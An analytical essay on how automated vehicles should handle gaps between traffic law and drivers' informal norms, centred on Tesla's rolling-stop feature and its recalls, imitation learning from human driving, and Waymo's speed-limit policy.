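# Informal driving norms and traffic law for automated vehicles

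## Written traffic rules, common practice and the automated driver

Traffic law sets written rules for driving, but drivers also follow unwritten practices, some of which break the law. Developers of automated vehicles have to decide what the software should do when law and practice conflict, and regulators have to decide what to allow.

California's vehicle code requires drivers to stop at a stop sign whether or not anyone is coming. In *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968), Feest recorded what 227 drivers did at a stop sign at the corner of Russell and Ellsworth in Berkeley, California, when there was no cross traffic. Eleven per cent came to a full stop. Seventy-two per cent made a rolling stop, also called a California stop, passing the sign very slowly without the wheels coming to rest. Most of the others slowed only slightly.

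Suppose a company's automated car approaches that sign. If it stops fully, it obeys the law, but roughly nine in ten drivers do not stop fully, so the driver behind may not expect it. If it rolls through, it fits in with the traffic, but the company has built a traffic violation into every car that runs the software. Tesla's software allowed rolling stops for a time, and the company recalled the feature in 2022. Unlike a person who rolls through a stop sign, a developer makes the decision for a whole fleet and usually leaves a record of it.

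### Rules, norms and tolerance

A formal rule is a requirement written in traffic law, such as the full stop at a stop sign. An informal norm is an unwritten practice that drivers follow and expect of each other, whether or not the law allows it. Social scientists also distinguish descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve of). The two often coincide, but they can differ on the road. In surveys by the British motoring organisation RAC, which Business Motoring's *Summer months see speeding spike as police find drivers doubling limit* summarised in July 2026, 55% of drivers said that the UK has a culture of speeding, while 86% supported measures against excessive speeding. A driver who does 34 mph in a 30 mph zone can sincerely support such measures if they take "excessive" to mean something like 50 mph.

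The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms more strictly, in terms of expectations. On her account, a social norm exists in a group when enough members know a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions: they expect most others to follow it, and they believe most others think they ought to follow it, perhaps with some penalty if they don't. A habit that people would keep regardless of what others did or thought is therefore not a social norm, however common it is.

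It isn't clear that the rolling stop passes Bicchieri's test, since drivers may roll simply to save time. There is some evidence that other drivers influence them. *Stop sign behaviour causes concern*, from Massey University, reports that drivers copied a car ahead that failed to stop, though a car ahead that did stop made no difference. However, people seem to approve of the full stop. Feest found that 21% of drivers with passengers stopped completely, compared with 10% of those driving alone, which he attributed to social pressure. This evidence is thin, because the gap shrank to three percentage points among white drivers, who made up most of his sample. Still, it suggests that the rolling stop is common without being especially admired.

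Other informal norms carry more moral weight. *Sharing social space with strangers*, a 2015 conference paper on driving etiquette, notes that drivers may judge one another morally for breaking informal rules as well as formal ones. People can therefore still think a car is behaving badly when it obeys every traffic law.

Enforcement tolerance is the margin by which drivers can break a rule before police usually act. Only 617 of the 22,158 moving violations cited in Berkeley in 1966 concerned stop signs, and Feest observed that the police seemed to cite these mainly alongside other offences or after accidents. He thought one could well argue that the "living law" permitted a rolling stop. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) traces such police discretion to the arrival of the motor car, when complicated new rules potentially made every driver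 an offender and so left a great deal to the judgement of the police. Tolerance does not amount to permission, because an officer who usually ignores rolling stops can still write a ticket for one.

### Who yields at a Swedish junction

In a 2005 study of yielding, the psychologists Gunilla Björklund and Lars Åberg examined the mixture of formal and informal rules. They asked 1,276 Swedish drivers, aged 18 to 74, how often they would give way to another driver in ten hypothetical crossing situations. The respondents knew that neither road was a major road, so the right-hand rule applied under Swedish law, which requires a driver to yield to traffic coming from the right.

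The side from which the other car came, the only factor that determines priority under the right-hand rule, was an important influence on drivers' answers. But the answers also varied with the other driver's behaviour and the width of the road, which Björklund and Åberg treated as cues for informal rules. They considered an informal rule to be in use when behaviour that supplements or contradicts the formal rules becomes common at a particular junction, so what drivers expect at one junction may not hold at the next.

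The respondents also differed in the informal rules they followed. One group said that they rarely yielded and another that they always did. A third mostly kept to the right-hand rule, and the remaining group changed its behaviour from junction to junction. An automated car programmed to expect everyone to obey the right-hand rule will therefore misjudge many of the drivers it meets, and there is no single alternative custom that it could be programmed to expect instead.

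Drivers' answers about imaginary junctions may differ from what they do at real ones. For her doctoral thesis, *Driver Interaction*, Björklund (2005) carried out a small field study at junctions and roundabouts, partly to check how far self-reports could be trusted. She concluded that drivers rely on informal rules, based on road design and other people's behaviour, as well as formal ones. She also found that irritation and aggression on the road depend largely on how drivers interact and interpret one another, and suggested that one irritated driver could set off a chain of others. Developers of automated vehicles therefore have a reason to consider informal rules as well as the law.

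### Three relations between law and practice

"Drivers don't follow the rules" covers several situations that call for different responses from a developer.

Some common driving practices, such as rolling stops and speeding, break clear rules, and most drivers who do these things know they are breaking them. An automated vehicle designed to copy them would break the law on purpose, but one that doesn't can confuse other people. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a review of research on how drivers interact, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of an automated car that waits three seconds at every stop sign, leaving the people around it wondering why it doesn't move. They do not want automated vehicles to violate traffic regulations in order to seem human. They argue that a vehicle should understand the norms human drivers follow, which it can do while obeying the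 law.

Merging is different because custom fills a gap in the law. Wang and colleagues point out that traffic law forbids drivers changing lanes in congestion from hitting anyone, but doesn't describe how to cooperate or compete for a space. Much of traffic law has similar gaps, since legislators wrote it for people who could be trusted to apply phrases like "reasonable care and attention". McLachlan and colleagues contrast this with the technical rules for manufacturers, which are precise and comparatively easy to translate into a form a computer can use. An automated car can learn from custom how to merge without breaking any rule, and without some such knowledge it may wait a long time at the end of the slip road.

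In the remaining situation, two rules conflict and drivers usually follow one of them. A truck has stopped to unload in a lane bordered by a solid line. The driver behind it may not cross the line, but also has a duty not to block the road without good reason. Most people check that the way is clear and go round. A strict reader might reply that waiting behind the truck is always lawful, so the rules don't really conflict. A legislature could settle the matter with an exception for stationary vehicles. Without one, software that gives the solid line absolute priority will wait until the truck has finished unloading.

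It can be hard to tell a conflict from a plain violation. Wang and colleagues describe a driver who crosses a solid white line to pass a car that is waiting to turn left. This looks like the truck case, but the car will turn shortly and the driver only wants to save time. They rightly classify it as a slight breach of the rules that improves traffic flow. A developer who permits the manoeuvre around the truck has to stop the software from doing the same around every slow car.

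### How often human drivers comply

Counts of full stops at stop signs depend heavily on whether the observer includes cars that had to stop anyway. Feest found that when there was no cross traffic at three Berkeley junctions, 14% of 391 drivers stopped fully and 62% made a rolling stop. When there was cross traffic, 78% stopped, which is close to the 75.5% that the psychologist Floyd Allport had reported in 1934 from more than 2,000 observations. Drivers at these junctions seem to have treated "stop" as meaning "give way".

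Rates also vary with the sign. The cycling-law blog post *Stop Sign Compliance* cites observations published by J. Trinkaus in 1997, in which full stops at a handful of residential junctions fell from about 37% to 1% over 17 years. According to the post, those signs seem to have been put up to slow traffic rather than to regulate priority, and drivers tend to disregard signs of that kind. In a newer, unofficial count for *Reckless on our Roads*, NBC Connecticut filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions and classed roughly 24% as full stops, nearly 71% as rolling stops and 5.5% as not stopping. None of these figures is a national estimate, but they all suggest that drivers ordinarily make a rolling stop at a stop sign on an empty American road.

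The evidence on speeding is much better because governments measure it by machine. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024, 44% did so on motorways, and 9% on single carriageways with the national limit of 60 mph. These figures cover free-flowing traffic away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras, and the department expects the share across the whole network to be lower. Only 4% of cars on 30 mph roads and 7% on motorways were more than 10 mph over the limit. The low figure for single carriageways is probably partly due to the roads themselves, since cars there averaged only 51 mph. Compliance has improved a little since 2018, when about half of cars on 30 mph roads and about half on motorways were speeding.

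American drivers speed more. The *National Traffic Speeds Survey III* (2018), a field survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, found that 68% of traffic on limited-access roads exceeded the speed limit in 2015. The share was between 56% and 58% on arterial and collector roads, which carry traffic between the motorways and local streets. Some 16% to 19% of traffic was at least 10 mph over the limit. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Most Coloradans speed on highways, new CDOT report says* (2026) reports that 73% of residents say they speed on main highways at least some of the time.

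### Who is driving, and how the software learns

These questions arise in different legal settings for driver-assistance systems and driverless vehicles. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises and remains legally the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system despite its name, so if it rolls through a stop sign, the person in the driver's seat is legally responsible for the violation. A driverless vehicle, such as a Waymo robotaxi, drives itself with no human responsible for watching the road.

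Traffic law assumes a human driver. McLachlan and colleagues describe two sets of rules that developed side by side, one governing how manufacturers build brakes and the other governing when drivers use them. In a driverless vehicle, the decision to brake becomes part of the product, and lawmakers have to work out who takes over each of the driver's duties. British drivers, for example, must make sure that children in the car wear seat belts. In a driverless car, that duty might pass to an adult passenger, or the car might have to check the belts itself and not continue unless they are fastened. Developers of driver-assistance software can leave choices about speeding and stop signs to the human, for instance through a setting for how far to exceed the limit, but developers of driverless vehicles have to make those choices themselves.

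Developers determine how driving software behaves in two main ways, which they often combine. They can write rules by hand, such as a rule that when the car detects a stop sign, it must brake to zero before the line, check for traffic, then proceed. With a rule like this, the programmer chooses the target speed explicitly. Developers can also use imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce recorded human driving. Each example pairs what the car's sensors registered with what the driver did, and training adjusts a neural network to reduce the difference between its output and the driver's action, without anyone writing an instruction about stop signs. If a network were trained on unfiltered data from Feest's drivers, only about one in seven stop-sign examples on a clear road would show a full stop, and the network would most likely learn to roll through. Once developers notice the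 habit and decide they don't want it, they can remove the rolling examples, give the full stops more weight, or add a hand-written rule.

Recordings of human drivers can also be used for prediction. In *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tavassoli, Cymbalist and colleagues (2019) measured how people in Los Angeles braked, slowed and pulled away at stop signs, and found clear evidence that many made rolling stops. They proposed that developers use such data to make automated vehicles drive more like people, for example to avoid rear-end collisions, and to help the vehicles anticipate what people will do. They listed the rolling stop as a behavior to anticipate. An automated car can expect the driver opposite to roll through a stop sign and still come to a full stop itself.

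### Norm-based alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, and much of the work takes human values or preferences as its target. Norm-based alignment, which has several philosophical defences, is the proposal that AI systems should be aligned with social norms and institutions instead. Driving is a good place to test it. The norms are observable, since anyone can film a junction and count rolling stops. The law is written down, so an observer can say where practice departs from it and by how much. Automated vehicles already share public roads with people who hold these norms, so their developers have had to settle on some behaviour. But the proposal leaves open what alignment with norms requires. At the Berkeley stop sign, it could mean the full stop that the vehicle code requires, the rolling stop that most drivers make, or whatever those drivers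 would approve of in somebody else's car.

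## Tesla's rolling-stop feature and its recall in 2022

Tesla introduced rolling stops on 20 October 2020, in a software update for a small group of customers testing FSD Beta, a pre-release version of Full Self-Driving, on public roads. It withdrew them in early 2022 after two meetings with NHTSA. The main account of the feature is Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with NHTSA on 27 January 2022. A recall formally requires a manufacturer to remedy a safety defect. Tesla could do this with a software update, so no owner had to take a car to a workshop.

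### Seven conditions for a rolling stop

A car rolled through a stop sign only if all of these conditions held:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. The software detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
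6. Visibility on the approach was sufficient.
7. Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If all seven conditions were met, the car went through the intersection at 0.1 to 5.6 mph without stopping first. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop.

Many drivers who roll through stop signs would probably say they only do it when nobody is there. Tesla's list looks like an attempt to turn that norm into conditions that software can check. The requirement that no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists be near the junction is the norm itself. The visibility requirement follows from it, because a junction can look empty when a hedge hides half of it. Most of the other conditions limit the damage if the software wrongly judges the junction to be empty. A slow car can stop quickly, traffic on a 30 mph road arrives more slowly than traffic on a 50 mph one, and at an all-way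 stop any car that the cameras missed ought to be stopping anyway.

On paper, this is stricter than what people do. At Feest's junctions in Berkeley, 22% of drivers failed to stop fully even when there was cross traffic, whereas Tesla designed its cars to stop whenever anyone relevant was nearby. But Tesla left "relevant", "near" and "sufficient" undefined, although it gave the speed to a tenth of a mile per hour. Human drivers can ignore a man walking his dog away from the junction and stop for a child standing at the kerb looking at a phone, without defining these words. Software needs a threshold, such as a minimum distance between a person's predicted path and the car's. Outsiders would need to know where Tesla had set that threshold to judge how safe the feature was.

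Drivers agreed to rolling stops by choosing a driving profile. FSD Beta had three profiles, "Chill", "Average" and "Assertive". SiliconANGLE (2022) quoted Tesla's description of the Assertive profile, under which cars "may perform rolling stops". Stumpf (2022), in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, reported the same warning for the Average profile. If he is right, a driver who chose Average because it sounded normal also authorised the car to roll through every stop sign that met the feature's conditions from then on.

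### From release to recall

Few cars had the feature in its first year. According to CBS News' *Tesla Recall*, an Associated Press report, owners were testing FSD in about 2,000 vehicles in the third quarter of 2021 and nearly 60,000 by late January 2022. As the fleet grew, people began to discuss the Assertive mode on social media, which prompted NHTSA to question Tesla (Insurance Journal, 2022). A critical letter to Tesla from Senator Blumenthal's office (2022) cites a Verge article of 9 January 2022 about the mode.

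NHTSA met Tesla the next day, and again on 19 January, to discuss the feature and its operating parameters. On 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 Model S, X, 3 and Y cars. It estimated that 100% of them had the defect, as expected when every car runs the same code. Tesla planned to release a software update in early February that would disable the function, which would stay disabled in later releases.

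Tesla called the recall decision voluntary in its recall report and wrote on its support page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, that it had acted "proactively". Tesla did formally make the decision, but only after keeping the feature on the road for fifteen months, and ten days after its first meeting with the regulator.

As of 27 January, Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries, deaths or warranty claims connected with the feature. This is weak evidence of safety, because only a couple of thousand cars had the software for most of the period. Tesla's report also did not include how many stop signs those cars had rolled through, so nobody outside the company could calculate a crash rate.

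### How quickly a rolling car can stop

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the feature on Twitter on 1 February. "There were no safety issues", he wrote, because the car "simply slowed to ~2 mph" and continued if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. The Next Web printed his tweet with one from the pro-Tesla account Whole Mars Catalog, which stressed that the behaviour was by design and made the ride more comfortable. Musk apparently agreed, writing "indeed".

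His argument is mostly about speed, and a short calculation shows how far it goes. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The highest speed Tesla allowed, 5.6 mph, is 2.5 m/s. Suppose the software takes half a second to register a person and apply the brakes, a supervising human takes one and a half seconds, and firm braking on a dry road slows the car at 7 m/s². On ice the deceleration might be only 1 m/s². These assumptions are round figures for illustration, not measurements of a Tesla.

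| Case | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 mph, software brakes, dry road | 1.25 m | 0.45 m | 1.7 m |
| 5.6 mph, human brakes, dry road | 3.75 m | 0.45 m | 4.2 m |
| 5.6 mph, software brakes, ice | 1.25 m | 3.1 m | 4.4 m |
| 2 mph, software brakes, dry road | 0.45 m | 0.06 m | 0.5 m |

From 30 mph, the same software on the same dry road would need nearly 20 metres to stop. A rolling Tesla, by contrast, could stop within half a car's length for a person it had detected. At the 2 mph that Musk mentioned, it would stop almost on the spot, but Tesla allowed nearly three times that speed, which makes the braking distance about eight times as long.

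Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, made the same case more strongly in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022). In the comments below the post, he argued that a rolling stop wouldn't cause anyone to hit a person at a junction, since a car at that speed can stop in 1.1 feet (about 34 centimetres). That distance is roughly right for braking alone, near the limit of tyre grip on a dry road, but it leaves out reaction time, which accounts for most of the distance in the table.

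The larger gap in the argument is that stopping distance matters only if something triggers the brakes. Philip Koopman, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that Tesla's machine-learning system can misidentify objects. He asked what would happen if FSD classified a child crossing the street as not "relevant". He added that towns commonly put four-way stops where children cross without a crossing guard, so the feature operated where this mistake would be worst. The software could also mistake a two-way stop for an all-way stop, in which case the cross traffic would have no stop sign and could arrive at 30 mph or more.

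Templeton responded to the point about perception by saying that a total failure to detect someone is dangerous everywhere the car drives. That is true, and even a car that stops fully will hit a person it hasn't detected if it then pulls away. But a full stop gives the car more time to detect them. A car that brakes and pulls away gently, at 2 m/s², and stands still for one second takes about 2.3 seconds longer to pass the line than a car rolling through at a steady 5.6 mph. A child running at 3 metres per second covers nearly 7 metres in that time, which could bring her out from behind a parked van and into the cameras' view. The supervising driver also has longer to notice that something is wrong. This doesn't show that rolling stops caused any collisions, but it does mean that low speed alone isn't enough to show they were safe.

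### A defect that worked as designed

State law governs stop signs, and NHTSA does not enforce state traffic codes. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents the state highway safety offices, told the Associated Press that it knew of no state where a rolling stop was legal. NHTSA based the recall on safety rather than on those laws, and its letter acknowledging the recall, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), described the consequence of the feature as a higher risk of a crash.

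The federal Vehicle Safety Act prohibits manufacturers from selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA told reporters that such defects include "intentional design choices that are unsafe". It needed this reading because the rolling-stop feature worked as Tesla intended. Tesla's recall of nearly 12,000 cars in November 2021 had involved a more conventional defect, a communication error that could set off false collision warnings or the emergency brakes. For the rolling-stop feature, Tesla named no federal safety standard that it broke, and nobody had reported a crash, so the case for a recall rested on a judgement that the intended behaviour was too risky.

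On this reasoning, the breach of state law matters only indirectly. If a state legalised rolling stops, NHTSA could still argue that software that performs them is unsafe. By the same reasoning, a feature that broke a state rule without endangering anyone would not be a federal defect.

Templeton thought this was a bold new use of power and probably a terrible idea. He pointed out that NHTSA had never objected to a car because it could do 100 mph, or because its cruise control could be set that high. Every other car on the market will drive straight through a stop sign if the driver doesn't brake, he argued, yet the agency was faulting Tesla for a system that braked but didn't stop completely. He also considered it unsettled whether NHTSA had the authority to do this.

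The comparison with cruise control is a good one, but it leaves out who makes the decision. A driver who sets cruise control to 100 mph has picked that speed and can read it on the dashboard, whereas a driver who chose a profile called "Average" let the software decide at each junction whether to break the law. A commenter on Templeton's post quoted Koopman as objecting that the software broke the law on the driver's behalf without asking each time, under conditions that Tesla disclosed only in the recall, while the driver carried the liability for hitting a cyclist or a child. The quotation is second-hand, but Templeton conceded that many users hadn't known the car could roll. He replied that they had knowingly accepted a prototype that could do thousands of illegal and dangerous things, most far worse than a rolling stop, and that the rolling stop was the only deliberate one.

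He is probably right about the relative danger, but that doesn't mean NHTSA should have left the feature alone. A company can remove a deliberate behaviour in one update, but may need years to work out why a car drifts into the wrong lane. A regulator with limited staff has reason to start with what the manufacturer can fix at once. Alain Kornhauser, who chairs autonomous vehicle engineering at Princeton, told the Associated Press, in a version of the story carried by WHDH, that the recall was an example of NHTSA doing its job, even if Tesla should have been more responsible to begin with.

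Other critics objected to copying drivers' habit of rolling through stop signs. Jonathan Adkins, the executive director of the governors' association, wanted carmakers to put safety first and not to take advantage of "some of our worst behaviors on the road". In Fierce Electronics' *Tesla's rolling stop leads to 53k vehicle recall*, the technology analyst Jack Gold saw no justification for a feature that violates traffic laws in many places, even if people normally drive that way.

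Templeton defended rolling stops. He noted that many countries hardly use stop signs and rely on yield signs and roundabouts, which drivers pass without stopping if the way is clear. Their safety records are better than America's, so he concluded that rolling through an empty junction can't be very dangerous. Koopman used the same comparison as a criticism, saying that a car that passes a stop sign at 5.6 mph is treating it as a yield sign. Templeton's evidence supports replacing many American stop signs, but it is weaker support for ignoring them. Engineers can choose junctions with good sight lines for yield signs, and everyone who uses those junctions knows that drivers may not stop. When a carmaker makes the same change in software, pedestrians still see a stop sign and may expect the car to stop.

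Tesla's formal position differed from Musk's. In *Important Safety Recall*, the letter it planned to send to owners at the end of March, the company stated that it had decided their cars had a defect relating to motor vehicle safety.

### The recall of February 2023

A year later, NHTSA raised a longer list of concerns about FSD Beta, which it had been testing as part of a wider investigation. On 25 January 2023 it asked Tesla to file a recall. Tesla agreed on 7 February, and the recall covered 362,758 vehicles, every car that had the software or was due to receive it. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), Tesla wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting "out of an abundance of caution". It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

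The recall covered four situations. Cars could drive through a junction on a yellow light that had been showing for some time, or go straight on from a turn-only lane. They could also respond badly to changes in the speed limit, partly because of the speed offset, a setting that lets the car exceed the detected limit by a margin the driver chooses. The fourth situation again involved stop signs. NHTSA complained that cars did not always come to a complete stop, as Krisher (2023) reported in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*.

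Tesla described the stop-sign problem differently, referring to "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", particularly when the junction was clear. It warned that the software could infringe "local traffic laws or customs" and that this could increase the risk of a collision. Defect reports do not usually treat customs as something a car can infringe. Read literally, the wording would also cover a car that waits at an empty junction long enough to annoy the driver behind, which breaks a custom but no law. NHTSA, by contrast, stated that its testing had revealed an unreasonable risk based on "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws", which ties federal safety to state traffic rules more closely than anything in the agency's 2022 letter.

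The 2023 problem was also harder to fix. In 2022 Tesla could describe the cause exactly, because its engineers had written the seven conditions, and it could fix the problem by switching the function off. In 2023 it reported no cause and promised an update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers", but gave no way to measure the improvement. Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon, doubted that a software update could fix everything on the list. He told Krisher that Tesla would have fixed these things long ago if it could have.

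Musk wrote that calling an over-the-air update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". The word does sound wrong to an owner whose car updates itself overnight, but a recall also obliges the manufacturer to write to every owner and file a public defect report. NHTSA's 2022 letter also required Tesla to submit eight quarterly status reports. If Tesla had removed the rolling stop in an ordinary update, the public might never have seen the seven conditions.

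### Rolling stops learned from video

Meanwhile, Tesla was replacing FSD's hand-written code with neural networks trained on video of human driving. Version 11 contained more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ for handling roundabouts, cyclists and other situations, and Tesla removed nearly all of it in version 12. Musk demonstrated an unreleased build in late August 2023, on a 45-minute drive around Palo Alto that he streamed live on X. Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk demonstrates Tesla FSD 12 in a live stream on X* (2023) includes a copy of the video edited for better sound. EV-a2z quotes Musk boasting during the drive that there was "no line of code that says stop at a stop sign".

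A car that learns from watching people would also learn from how they behave at stop signs. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software, was with Elon Musk on a test drive of FSD V12 and cited Tesla's analysis of that behaviour. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports him saying that only 0.5% of humans stop at stop signs. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first puts the share at barely 5%, and his companion corrects him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at all stop signs.

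These versions differ more than they seem to. If 0.5% of all encounters with a stop sign end in a full stop, ten thousand randomly chosen clips of stop signs would include about 50 full stops, and a network that always rolled would match the human driver 99.5% of the time. Tesla would have to count each full stop about 199 times to give full stops as much influence in training as rolling ones. If the share were 14%, as Feest counted in Berkeley, Tesla would have to count each one about six times.

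If instead 0.5% of drivers stop fully at every sign they meet, the data could contain plenty of full stops. For example, a driver who stops fully at a random 60% of signs has only about a 0.6% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Neither article explains how Tesla chose its sample or how slow a car had to be to count as stopped. A car's speed sensor can also detect slow movement that a roadside observer would count as a stop, which may explain part of the gap between Tesla's figure and the roadside counts. The 0.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how people drive, though it is still good evidence that Tesla's engineers considered full stops scarce in their training data.

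In *Cars that learn from humans*, a chapter of his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson describes how human labellers graded video clips of Tesla customers' driving so that the network would learn only from people who had handled a situation well. Musk told the labellers to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". This would remove a lot of bad driving, but probably not rolling stops. A passenger who gives five stars is unlikely to have checked whether the car stopped completely at each stop sign, and might well prefer the smoother ride.

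The target that Musk set for the engineers may also have favoured rolling stops. He wanted them to maximise the number of miles between human interventions, and they displayed the current figure on 85-inch screens in the office. People intervene when a car does something they wouldn't do themselves. Isaacson reports that on a test drive in April 2023, Musk intervened only a couple of times, tapping the accelerator when he found the car too cautious, for example when it yielded too readily at a four-way stop. If the metric counts such taps, a car that stops fully at empty junctions will score worse with impatient owners than one that rolls, and few owners who roll through stop signs themselves will take over to prevent the car from doing so.

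Version 12 would therefore most likely have learned to roll through stop signs if Tesla had relied only on the data and the metric. According to Kothari, Musk explained that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the stop sign because regulators insisted. The 2022 dispute thus affected Tesla's choice of training examples, which had to counter the habits of most of its customers. This didn't fully succeed, at least in that build. At one junction during the livestream, the car slowed, drove over the painted stop line and continued without stopping.

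A learned rolling stop is harder to regulate than the one Tesla wrote by hand. The 2020 feature had a speed cap and a list of conditions that NHTSA could read and discuss. A network that rolls through a stop sign because people in its training videos did so has no such list, so nobody can look up whether it would also roll at 7 mph, at a two-way stop, or with a cyclist thirty metres away. The regulator has to find out by testing, and the company has to retrain the network and test again. Isaacson also wrote of a federal study on whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human habits that blur the rules, such as creeping at stop signs. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach*, which reported this in September 2023, attributes the study to the "National Highway Safety Board", presumably meaning NHTSA.

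A video from Musk or an owner can show that one version of the software rolled through one stop sign, but not how often this happens. Unless the screen is visible, it may also not show which settings the driver had chosen. Official documents usually draw on more than one incident, but opening an investigation doesn't mean an agency has found a defect. NHTSA's notice opening its 2025 investigation of FSD describes, among other things, cars that entered junctions against a red light and crashed, injuring someone in four cases. At least some of those cars appear to have stopped completely first.

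## Keeping up with speeding traffic in the United States

In August 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving car project, told Reuters that the cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph. He argued that a car going slower than the speeding traffic around it could be a danger, so Google's cars would accelerate to keep up (BBC's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*). ITS International's *Google's self-driving cars can 'exceed the speed limit to aid safety'* (2014) adds that the cars mostly stayed within the limit and exceeded it only when traffic conditions warranted it.

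Dolgov claimed that obeying the speed limit could do harm, which goes further than Musk's later claim that rolling stops were harmless. If Dolgov was right, a developer who programs a car to keep to the limit on a fast road puts its passengers and the people behind them at risk.

### Waymo's speed policy

Google's project became Waymo, where Dolgov is now co-chief executive. The company has dropped the 10 mph margin as a general policy, and its software follows the applicable speed limits, according to its blog post *Past the limit* (2023). Over ten days in May 2023, Waymo's driverless cars recorded the speeds of nearby vehicles in San Francisco and Phoenix on roads with limits between 25 and 45 mph. In more than a million observations, drivers exceeded the limit between 27% and 47% of the time, depending on the posted limit, and exceeded it by more than 5 mph between 7% and 21% of the time.

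Waymo has a commercial interest in showing how much people speed. Its cars also affected the speeds they measured, since drivers stuck behind one on a single-lane street couldn't speed. That may partly explain why these figures are lower than the 56% to 58% that NHTSA's national survey found on arterial and collector roads.

The post also gives an example in which a driver going 30 mph takes 0.7 seconds to react, brakes hard, and stops just short of an object 86 feet away. At 35 mph, the same driver hits the object at 20.8 mph.

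Waymo began taking public riders onto freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), did not mention speed, but the company told reporters that the cars would keep up with traffic, up to the speed limit (Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025)). The limit is often 65 mph (eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*). Lee (2025), in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, reported that the cars would obey it except in rare situations, and might therefore travel much more slowly than the traffic around them. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* describes the speed policy as applying "for now", and quotes a rider who gave his trip a B-plus and wished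 the car could go faster.

Obeying the speed limit adds little time to a trip. Driving 20 miles takes 18.5 minutes at 65 mph and 16 minutes at 75 mph. Staying off the freeway adds far more. Lee describes a 2023 race near Phoenix in which a Tesla on the interstate covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo on surface streets took nearly 55.

In November 2026 Waymo withdrew its cars from all US freeways after California banned them from the state's. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports that the cars had entered lanes closed for roadworks 11 times since the start of October, and that one had tried to pass two highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Neither problem had to do with driving at the speed limit. Waymo had already sent its fleet a software update to address these problems, according to KJZZ's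 *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), so the question of freeway speed will probably come up again.

### Solomon's curve

After the freeway launch, *Waymo's Highway Launch*, from the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy, criticized Waymo with an argument that the company's own Dolgov had made earlier. It argued that a car doing 65 mph in traffic doing 75 to 80 is "a rolling obstacle" because other drivers have to brake, change lanes and overtake, and it cited Solomon as evidence.

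David Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964) compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers who had crashed on American rural highways with speeds measured in ordinary traffic on the same roads. This let him estimate how often drivers at each speed crashed per mile travelled. The crash rate followed a U-shaped curve, lowest for drivers near the average speed and climbing steeply for those well above or below it. On a simple reading, driving 10 mph slower than everyone else is about as risky as driving 10 mph faster.

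Driving slower or faster than surrounding traffic could plausibly raise crash risk because it leads to more overtaking. Suppose 1,200 cars an hour travel along a freeway at 75 mph, and one car travels at 65. The slow car takes 9.2 minutes to cover ten miles and the others take 8, so the roughly 25 cars that start up to 1.2 minutes behind it will overtake it. A car at 85 mph would overtake about 19 cars over the same distance, while a car at 75 would neither overtake nor be overtaken. In 1971 the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer showed that a plot of overtakings against speed is U-shaped, much like Solomon's crash curve, with the fewest overtakings near the median speed.

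But overtaking doesn't always lead to a crash, and the errors in Solomon's data matter most for slow cars. He took the speeds of crashed cars from accident reports, which relied largely on estimates by drivers, witnesses and police. Very few cars travel far below the average speed, so a few errors can badly distort their crash rate. Suppose 1% of traffic travels at least 20 mph below the average and driving slowly carries no extra risk. About 10 of every 1,000 cars that crash should then come from this group. If the police wrongly put 50 of the others in it, perhaps because those drivers had braked before the impact, the group will appear to crash six times as often as it does.

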